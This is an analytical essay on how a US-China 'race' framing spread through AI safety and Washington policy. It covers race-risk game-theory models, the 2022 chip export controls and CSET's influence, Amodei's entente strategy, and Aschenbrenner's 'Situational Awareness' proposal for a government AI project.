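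The ideas that gave the race its urgency came from people worried about AI, not from the Pentagon. They had spent years debating "short timelines" (AGI is near), "fast takeoffs" (it will arrive suddenly) and decisive strategic advantage as reasons for caution. Transformer reports that Washington policy circles took up these ideas after ChatGPT. Together, the ideas also support racing, because if AGI is close and its first owner will dominate everyone else, coming second looks intolerable. A conventional defense analyst who expected AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, would have had less reason to race than an AI risk researcher who held those three beliefs and feared Beijing.

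In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft. Allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they moved toward democracy. Those that refused would face a superior military. The plan passed from a security think tank to the head of an AI company. But Amodei is not a national security veteran, and the credit doesn't show who at RAND thought of the plan or what he would have written without the draft.

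### Ways a field can absorb the framing

The simplest route to a race framing is selection. An organization hires people who already think about rival states, and its average view changes even though nobody in it has changed their mind. Hiring former intelligence analysts could have this effect, but so could hiring civilians, because a researcher who thinks the rivalry with China is central has more reason than most to apply for a job in Washington. If selection explains the shift, people's writing should be much the same before and after they were hired, and the organization's output should change as its staff changes.

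In translation, by contrast, the speaker keeps the old goal and changes the words. Leicht suspects that some people predict a government takeover of AI mainly to impress on officials that AI will be very important. Suppose an analyst wants laboratories to protect their models from theft. She writes that Chinese spies will steal them, which is true enough, and an official funds better security. The official may also conclude that safety tests are a luxury while China is catching up. The analyst's memo would then have helped speed up a race she never believed in. Translation can therefore do damage even when everyone involved remains privately cautious, and a survey of private opinions would miss it.

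A third possibility is that people adopt the race framing because dissent is too damaging. The main testimony for this is hearsay. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about a congressional commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, gave his impression that people in the movement mostly became hawkish after spending time in Washington. He thought it was damaging there to appear friendly to China, and even harder to hold that AI will be enormously powerful but that there is no urgency about beating China to it. He suggested that people who worked on policy began to adopt the easier position.

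Other people in the discussion remembered things differently. One recalled CSET as a center known for opposing escalation with China. Another thought "we need to beat China" had been the mainstream view in the wider movement shortly before ChatGPT came out. If so, people held it without ever working in Washington. A third reported very hawkish talk at a recent AI security conference in Las Vegas, but was grateful for Helen Toner's efforts to dispel such views. The thread also contains a rumor that many policy people close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, which the person who repeated it thought was at most 50% likely to be true. All of this is weak evidence. Habryka's explanation is plausible, but a person who faces a social penalty may either change his mind or just keep quiet. If most keep quiet, the field is less hawkish than it sounds and could change back quickly.

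Funding can spread a view without persuading or pressuring anyone, because it determines which existing views get staff and an audience. Open Philanthropy supported CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, so its choices affected who spoke for AI safety in Washington. But when it explained its reasons in 2019, it warned against the pursuit of superiority, while companies have openly funded efforts to promote it. Leading the Future, a political fund started in August 2025 by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised over $100 million, about as much as Open Philanthropy granted CSET over several years. The fund was set up to back friendly candidates and oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority." If funding explains why Washington talks about a race, company money is a more likely cause than Open Philanthropy's grants.

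### Leicht on predictions that come true

Leicht describes a feedback loop that could run without any veterans. Prominent people predict that the security services will soon take charge of AI. Policy groups then fit their concerns into the framework they expect. They write papers on how the government should take charge, and fewer people ask whether it should. Money and attention follow, and later observers take this activity as evidence that the prediction was right.

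He wrote in March 2025, a week after the "Superintelligence Strategy" paper, which he thought took for granted a trend that was far from certain. He argued that the government had no need to pay for rapid progress because private investors were already doing so. Current models were close to reliable enough for office work but much further from reliable enough for military operations. A takeover would have cost a great deal of public money, and the technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted the government to leave the industry alone. He granted that a sudden shock could remove these obstacles.

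Leicht gives five objections to rapid securitization:

1. It removes the usual checks on policy. Officials can tell outside experts that they don't know what the secret systems can do, and can withhold decisions from the public on grounds of national security. People without privileged access drop out of the debate.
2. It is very hard to reverse.
3. It makes conflict more likely. Countries shut out of the best AI would fall far behind, and some might go to war before a rival's advantage became decisive.
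4. It could damage an American industry that leads the world, by weakening competition and driving away revenue and venture capital.
5. It could make AI less safe, because military competitors in a hurry cut corners.

The fourth objection should also trouble a China hawk, which is why Leicht thinks free-marketeers and isolationists could join safety advocates in a coalition against securitization. The third objection is weaker because, as Leicht concedes, a powerful enough technology might destabilize the world even in civilian hands, in which case a security response would be needed anyway.

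Leicht's argument is hard to test, because a prediction that helps cause an event leaves the same record as one that merely foresees it. Later events support only part of the argument. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its action plan under the slogan "Winning the AI Race", and RealClearWorld's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) describes the government as now treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. The plan called for faster government purchases of AI, especially by the Defense Department, but it also called for removing regulatory barriers and left development to private companies. Race framing had reached the top of the government without the takeover that Leicht feared, so its spread is not evidence that a takeover is coming.

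An anecdote from China suggests that such language can reinforce itself across borders. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed to its opening line, about a race for global dominance, and told the group that it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it fits critics' worry that American talk of racing weakens the Chinese who would rather not race. By June 2026, academics were criticizing the race metaphor itself. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, examines the metaphor's limits and origins.

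### How official texts use the word "safety"

If race framing had taken over official language, it might show in how governments write about AI safety. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang collected policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. They turned each collection into a network linking terms that tend to occur within 15 words of each other. They then measured which terms had the most links, which were linked to other well-connected terms, and which were most closely associated with "safety". The association score is 0 when two terms appear together no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always appear together.

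| Texts | Best-connected term | Terms closest to "safety" | What the officials govern, on the authors' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | high risk (0.37) | health (0.52), security (0.32) | A product that needs certification |
| United States | risk (0.39) | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | A system to make more reliable, sector by sector |
| China | *anquan* (0.29) | stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | Infrastructure that must not disturb social order |

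The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese official doesn't have to choose between the two when writing about AI. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things, and that this makes cooperation harder even when all sides want it.

The American list is the more relevant one for the argument about veterans. None of the 20 terms closest to "safety" concerns China, rivals or war, and "security" ranks only tenth, with a score of 0.15. That counts a little against the idea that a security outlook had captured the official language of AI safety, but the evidence is weak. Race language would more likely appear near words such as "leadership" or "dominance", and the texts begin in 2023, too late for a comparison with the years before the field hired veterans. The American collection also appears to be small. "Robustness", the strongest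 American association, appears in just 15 of the 15-word windows that the program examined. If the window moves one word at a time, a single use of the word would produce that number, so the association may rest on one sentence. The European result looks solid, since "health" appears in 975 windows of the European texts.

### What a race does to safety

Race framing would do little harm if people could race and take care at the same time. The model of Armstrong and colleagues shows why they might not. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has five variables:

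- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* sets how much capability matters. When it is high, skimping on safety gains a team little.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins with an AI that works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

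If two teams have *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is, both choose the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds a risk *ε* of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss from this added risk, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(2*e*) = 0.75. The chance of disaster is therefore 25 percent, although both teams would be better off if both took full precautions.

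The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for *µ* = 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Race framing acts on enmity, *e*. Persuading a laboratory or a government that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a catastrophe moves *e* toward 1, which makes disaster more likely in every column. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion ended in a dispute about this number. One participant thought a race was a mistake even if there were only a 5 percent chance that AI would be hard to control. Another replied that hawks see an AI loyal to Beijing as nearly as bad as one that nobody controls, but objected to that view because China's values presumably include people being alive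 and mostly well.

*Racing to the Precipice* stresses that information makes the race more dangerous. The figures support this, but most of the increase in the table comes from teams learning about themselves. With two teams at full enmity, learning their own capabilities raises the risk from 25 to 50 percent, and learning about the rival adds only two more points. At half enmity, knowing about the rival lowers the risk slightly. Knowing about the rival does much more harm where capability counts for more. With *µ* = 3 and two teams at full enmity, the risk is 15 percent if each knows only its own capability and 30 percent if each also knows the other's. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. If it also knows its rival's capability, it cuts corners whenever the two are close, even if both are strong. The paper therefore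 suggests encouraging teams to keep what they know secret when capability or enmity is high, and to share more when both are low.

Supporters of chip controls, and others who want America to stay well ahead, could also use the model to argue that a wide lead lets the leader be careful. When all teams know each other's capability, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, while one who is 0.5 ahead chooses 0.5. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a later model of the same kind, has a broadly similar result. The side that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology if it is not very capable or if the two sides are only moderately hostile.

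Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In the 2013 model the best score always wins, which is unlike real research. They have two states, and a number *m*, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead in performance is worth. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two states' scores, the first wins with probability

e^(*m k*₁) / (e^(*m k*₁) + e^(*m k*₂))

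where e is the mathematical constant and has nothing to do with enmity. Suppose two equally capable states choose the same safety level, and one then cuts its own by 0.1. When *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52 percent, which is hardly worth a disaster. When *m* is 6 its chance is about 65 percent, and when *m* is 60 it is nearly certain to win.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness (*m*), which is how surely a small lead wins the race. Decisiveness also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. States that discover they are far apart relax, while states that discover they are nearly level cut corners, and the second effect dominates only if a tiny lead decides the race. A belief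 in decisive strategic advantage differs slightly from a belief in high *m*, because it concerns the size of the prize. Someone who holds both beliefs will see every month of delay as a serious risk.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side gains less safety from its own caution, and both become more willing to take risks. This matches AI more closely, because laboratories in second and third place also build and release powerful systems.

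Neither model allows for treaties, and both assume that any information a state has about its rival is true, although much of the argument about race framing is over claims that may be false. In one of the historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, a false belief fed an arms race. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States thought it was behind and built quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, but the buildup continued, and by 1965 the United States had produced more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. Still, this case offers support both for and against recruiting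 intelligence professionals, since the Air Force's own estimate fed the race and better intelligence exposed the mistake, though four years too late to prevent the race.

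## China policy and the chip export controls

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, all but stopped sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI. Several officials who designed the policy had recommended something like it at CSET a year or two earlier. The controls are therefore the best place to look for evidence that people from institutions funded by donors concerned about AI risk changed a government's China policy.

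### What the rules restricted

Companies now needed a license to sell a powerful AI chip to anyone in China, and BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", so in practice the requirement was a ban. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the ban covered chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition aimed the ban at chips built to work together in data centers and spared those in game consoles. Requiring both conditions also left a loophole, because a chip that fell short on either one stayed legal. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon developed modified versions for China, the A800 and H800.

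A ban on sales alone might have helped Chinese chip designers by handing them Nvidia's customers, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also moved to stop them from getting their own advanced chips made. It invoked the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere with American technology. Because every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment, a Chinese company could not design an advanced AI chip and have it made abroad. Making the chip in China was also difficult. The bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists restrictions on equipment for Chinese factories that make processors at 16 or 14 nanometers and below, or advanced memory chips. Americans needed a license even to give such factories technical help, and BIS also restricted the parts that China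 would need to build its own chipmaking machines.

Allen pointed out that the new rules went further than keeping China behind. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had reached mass production at 14 nanometers only that year, eight years after Intel, and the rules were meant to shut down that production line.

In its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its own citizens. It also said China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. Earlier attempts to block only military buyers had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, but as Allen describes, the centers bought them through shell companies and went on building world-class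 machines. The Cairo Review objects that the companies developing China's best AI models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. That may be true, but it doesn't address the worry that civilian buyers would pass the chips on to the military.

The official reasons for the controls did not include AGI, accidents or loss of control. The designers may have had these worries and put them in terms the Commerce Department could use, or the military reasons may have been the real ones. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, later told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that while in office he took very seriously the possibility of transformative AI within a few years. He also said he found the existential questions too "imponderable" to be his main focus.

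Citing an urgent need to counter China, BIS skipped the public comment period that one kind of rule would have required. It invited comments afterward. This is a small but clear case of securitization theory's prediction that appeals to security let officials bypass ordinary procedures.

### From CSET papers to the White House

The written record begins in February 2020 with *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, a CSET brief by Carrick Flynn, who had been assistant director of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. That September, Jason Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral controls on the machines that make advanced chips. Saif Khan, who had written repeatedly on the subject at CSET, made a similar case to the Senate in March 2021. Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra also co-authored CSET reports calling for tighter control of chips and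 equipment, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

All of them except Flynn were in the Biden administration by the end of 2021, on the National Security Council or in the White House science office. The Wire China spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, and several named Chhabra as a key architect who brought the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments into line. A former Commerce official said that Chhabra's group took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go." The work was well advanced by Christmas 2021. At a party that season, Sullivan asked why the United States shouldn't also use the foreign direct product rule against Russia if it was planning to use it against China. Biden had approved the China controls by early 2022.

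Jacobin concluded that the export bans "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. It relied on careers and publications, which would look the same whether CSET's staff persuaded the government or the government hired them because it already agreed with them. The Wire China's interviews are better evidence, and they support part of the charge. Former CSET staff turned their own proposals into a plan. However, they were told to work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, so someone above them wanted a policy of this kind before they had government jobs.

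### Who else wanted the controls

The first Trump administration had already built most of the export control tools. In 2019 it put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. This did little, because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States weren't American exports. In 2020 the administration closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making Huawei's chips. It also blacklisted SMIC and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. None of this depended on CSET. Chris McGuire, who led research at the National Security Commission on AI at the time, told The Wire China that the Trump administration had shown that the regulatory tools could cut China off.

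The commission also recommended export controls in its 2021 report to Congress. As a rival explanation for the policy, it is less independent of CSET than it looks, because Matheny served on it while running CSET, and McGuire later joined the same group in the White House. Allen called CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside government on the question. The commission's advice was also milder than the policy. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. In September 2022, Sullivan told a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group associated with the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, that a lead of "a couple of generations" was no longer enough and that America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

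Sullivan presented that doctrine in public, but it is hard to say where he got it. The Cairo Review says former CSET officials heavily influenced his thinking on China and technology controls. His concern about Chinese technology was on record by July 2021, when he called Beijing's surveillance network part of an authoritarian counterattack (White House, 2021), but CSET alumni were already arriving by then. Former officials recalled that Biden himself wanted the chip controls narrow, but told his team to "go for the jugular" on competition with China in general.

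Congress had provided the legal authority for the controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which passed before CSET existed. Both parties welcomed the controls. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100 chip, which was about to enter full production. China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit, also made the controls politically easier to impose.

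Some controls on chipmaking equipment would probably have come without CSET, since the previous administration was already moving that way and the new one asked for them immediately. CSET more plausibly influenced the breadth of the policy and its extension to AI chips themselves, which The Wire China describes as a critical addition to the original plan. CSET probably contributed to these decisions, but saying it directed them would overstate its role.

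The case lends much less support to the complaint that national security veterans changed the AI risk field. Matheny had run an intelligence research agency, but Flynn came from AI governance research at Oxford and Buchanan from Georgetown's faculty. Flynn's brief suggests that someone could come to favor chip controls out of concern about advanced AI, without a career in defense. The Cairo Review traces the idea partly to such people. They had developed "compute governance", the view that controlling computing hardware is a practical way to control AI, and only gradually settled on China as its main target.

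### Was CSET hawkish?

CSET's defenders reply that in its early years it was known for countering exaggerated fears of Chinese AI. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), by Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, estimated that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, not the tens of billions that some commentators had claimed. *Messier than Oil* (2020), by Husanjot Chahal, Ryan Fedasiuk and Flynn himself, examined how hard it is to judge which country has the better data for military AI, and undercut the popular idea that China's population alone gives it the advantage.

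These reports count against the claim that CSET existed to frighten Washington. They don't show that it opposed confrontation, though, because a low estimate of China's abilities can support export controls. Cutting off a rival's chips makes sense only if the rival can't make its own, and CSET's analysts thought China couldn't. In his Senate testimony, Khan called for controls to ensure that democracies led in advanced chips, but he also wanted to work with China to "build confidence and avoid races to the bottom".

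### Denying chips and racing

Some people in the AI risk field could support chip export controls in good conscience because the controls slow China down without directly bringing anyone closer to AGI. In practice, the controls came with efforts to speed up American AI development. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as "one half of a paired strategy", the other half being American industrial policy and partnerships meant to widen the gap in computing power.

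In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader who knows its rivals' capability sets its safety level at its lead divided by its enmity, so chip controls could make a race safer or more dangerous. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, which gives a safety level of 0.4. If the controls raise the lead to 0.3 and enmity stays the same, safety rises to 0.6. But if they also embitter both sides and raise enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.3, and disaster becomes more likely than it was before the controls. Until safety reaches its maximum, controls reduce the risk in this model only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

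There is evidence of hostility between the United States and China, though nobody can measure how much. The Wire China reports that the export controls set off a cycle of retaliation in which China restricted exports of critical minerals and rare earths. An article in The Cairo Review warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. The same article argues that American policy has blocked any international system for AI safety, because no such system can work without China.

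Washington and Beijing reached an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons in 2024, two years into the export controls, so the controls did not block cooperation entirely. Sullivan described his approach as "compete like hell" while managing the competition so that it doesn't become conflict. One agreement in two years is a modest result, however, and the controls may have prevented others that we can't know about.

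Export controls can also fail by pushing the rival to replace what it has lost. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls gained time but encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own hardware and to get more from fewer chips. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that Beijing committed itself to self-reliance long ago, for strategic reasons, and that selling it chips won't change its mind. If she is right, China would have pursued self-reliance even without the controls, though perhaps more slowly, which weakens this objection to them.

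### The entente strategy and its critics

Under Dario Amodei's entente strategy, allied democracies would deny chips to their rivals while racing to build powerful AI themselves. They would later offer to share the benefits, but this offer depends on "isolating our worst adversaries", as quoted in The Cairo Review, until those adversaries are better off accepting it than refusing.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Amodei wrote an essay explaining why a short lead might be enough. He argued that if China couldn't get millions of chips, the United States and its allies would at least temporarily be the only ones with the most powerful models. Because AI can help make better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage," though he did not claim that this was certain.

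The plan may appeal to someone worried about AI safety because a coalition far enough ahead could slow down near the end without losing its lead, and it would end the competition by making its rivals an offer rather than permanently excluding them. But its members would have to move quickly first, and Beijing would have a strong reason to hurry or to interfere before the lead becomes permanent. Amodei himself warned in 2017 that an AI race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". He might answer that the race is already happening whether or not anyone wants it, so the only choice left is who leads.

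His plan belongs to a wider outlook that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called "AGI realism". It holds that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. Its critics make several arguments drawn from international relations:

- Better technology often fails to win wars. The United States spent about $2.3 trillion in Afghanistan, a country whose economy is more than a thousand times smaller than its own, and still withdrew. Most wars are limited, and political will matters as much as weapons.
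- A lead may not last. If AI improves steadily, with no sudden jump to superintelligence, rivals will catch up unless the leader uses force to stop them.
- Other states tend to band together against a dominant power, so an attempt to make the world safe under one leader could provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent.

The Afghan comparison is the weakest of these, since believers in AGI expect a far larger advantage than better aircraft and drones provide. The argument about lasting leads is stronger, because the entente strategy depends on the temporary advantage becoming permanent, and Amodei says only that it could. Opposing AGI realism doesn't require opposing every export control. A government could restrict the most dangerous uses of chips while negotiating with China, without announcing that it intends to dominate.

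### What Beijing is trying to do

Much of the case for the entente strategy depends on whether China is racing toward AGI. Transformer finds little sign of this in official plans. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and focuses on spreading AI through industry to support the economy and cope with an aging population. China's March 2026 five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Above all, the government has made no concerted effort to take central control of the country's computing power, which a serious state-led AGI program would need.

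Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but they have much less money to do it with. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think it will need a body that can act in the physical world.

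This is good evidence that American talk of a single race to AGI misdescribes Chinese policy, but it has two weaknesses. A government that had started a secret program would not put it in a published plan. And China's modest aims may partly result from the controls. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If they had as many chips as their American rivals, they might adopt the same goals.

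The official reasons for the 2022 controls concerned weapons, military planning and surveillance, so they don't depend on whether China cares about AGI. Michael Horowitz, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, cites research by CSET and others suggesting that the Chinese military is eager for American chips. The evidence about Beijing's aims therefore weakens the case for racing China to AGI much more than the case for denying it chips.

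### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Biden's officials kept tightening the rules until they left office, and the second Trump administration has moved in both directions.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's Commerce Department bans the A800 and H800 and extends the controls to foreign facilities of companies headquartered in China |
| December 2024 | It restricts high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment |
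| January 2025 | It issues the AI diffusion rule, a framework for controlling AI chip sales worldwide |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration bans the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| May 2025 | It withdraws the diffusion rule |
| August 2025 | It allows sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| Late 2025 | It announces that it will approve sales of the much stronger H200, for a 25 percent fee |

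Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations stressed that China gave nothing in return for the H200 decision. He attributed the decision largely to lobbying from inside and outside the administration. By January 2026, a *Wired* headline, listed by CSET's *Nvidia's Campaign to Sell AI Chips to China Finally Pays Off* (2026), credited Nvidia's campaign. Despite this loosening, the government restricted exports of one of Anthropic's models in June 2026, as ChinaTalk discussed.

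The reversal is a rough test of how much the CSET alumni had mattered. They left with Biden, the new administration made deep cuts to the National Security Council staff that had driven export policy, and the chip controls weakened within months. The test is rough because the president and his advisers' beliefs about AI changed at the same time. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, held that America wins when the world runs on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". As Transformer observes, the case for cutting off China's chips starts to weaken if there is no AGI finish line. Trump's officials kept the race framing but used it to justify selling chips that Biden's officials had used it to ban, so the framing alone can't explain either policy.

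McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the H200 approval a "sea change". He said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that Huawei's published plans included nothing as capable until 2028. Chinese models were several months behind American ones, and he expected the gap to shrink if China could buy as many chips as it wanted. He had helped create the policy Trump was undoing, which gave him a reason to favor it. Jack Clark of Anthropic, another supporter of the controls, had argued in May 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power.

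## Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

An AI Manhattan Project is meant to speed up AI development in the United States, whereas chip controls are meant to slow a rival. A former OpenAI researcher in his early twenties, who had never had a career in defense or intelligence, wrote the best-known proposal for such a project. His authorship is evidence against the claim that security veterans steered the field toward this plan.

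### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner started at Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19 as valedictorian, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He worked for the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived grantmaker close to effective altruism, and then on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company treated this as a leak. When he published his 165-page essay series that June, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) introduced him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. He therefore stood to gain if other investors came to share his forecast, though that doesn't make the forecast wrong.

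The argument in *Situational Awareness* depends on a forecast of AI progress, which Aschenbrenner measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power behind the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added about as much again, for a combined factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. The previous four years had taken models from roughly a preschooler's abilities (GPT-2) to a smart high-schooler's (GPT-4), so he expected another jump of that size by 2027, helped by changes that turn chatbots into agents that work on their own. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that hundreds of millions of AGIs could then do AI research, compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

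The growth rates measure the inputs to a model, and only the comparison with schoolchildren connects them to what the model can do. The second step also assumes that adding researchers speeds up research enormously, even if they have to share the same computers. Still, the technical forecast has held up better than many readers expected. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) reviewed the predictions as of May 21, 2026, and judged that most of the technology and infrastructure predictions he examined had come true, gained support or stayed on track.

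Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* describes two things a spy could steal. One is a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished AI system. The other is algorithmic secrets, the technical ideas needed to build the next system, which an employee could pass on in a conversation. Aschenbrenner estimated that chip controls raised the cost of computing for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold, while stolen secrets could be worth a tenfold or greater increase in computing power. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any laboratory, placed itself at level 0 on a scale where, by his reading, stopping North Korea takes level 3 and seriously trying to stop the most capable states takes level 4. He concluded that only a government could provide enough security, because only a government can vet employees intensively, threaten to imprison leakers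 and guard data centers like military bases.

He had one solid piece of evidence, the recent arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. His other evidence was weaker. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who compared laboratory security to Swiss cheese and said his "own assumption" was that China was downloading everything nightly. A year later, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, described all the leading laboratories as "almost certainly" penetrated. War on the Rocks then cited that report alongside the Swiss cheese comparison. Gladstone had spent a year on its own research and was not just repeating Andreessen, but the public version of its report is redacted, so outsiders can't easily judge how much better supported the claim had become.

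History also complicates the security argument. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies infiltrated the original Manhattan Project, and infers that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. A government project might therefore fail to protect ideas even if it protected model weights well.

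*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that China could compete with the United States if it also stole algorithms. Chinese factories could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and Aschenbrenner thought Huawei's AI chip was only two to three times worse for the money than an equivalent Nvidia chip. He expected the largest data centers to run short of electricity before they ran short of chips, and in a decade China had built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. But the Chinese program that he said America must beat was a prediction of what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and official Chinese plans have since given that prediction little support.

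Aschenbrenner illustrates the stakes with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had at least 20,000. He argues that if superintelligence compresses a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give as large an advantage as the coalition had. The arithmetic is correct, but he assumes the tenfold speedup. New weapons also have to be manufactured and field-tested, and troops have to be trained to use them. He mentions such frictions but does not estimate them.

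He goes further and argues that the leader could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used, by tracking submarines and sending in swarms of mouse-sized drones. The political scientist James Fearon rejects this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon argues that nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions, and that the defender can respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from any network and other ways of delivering a bomb. Even a country far ahead in AI therefore could not safely invade a nuclear rival. If Fearon is right, coming second would be bad but survivable, and the race would be much less urgent.

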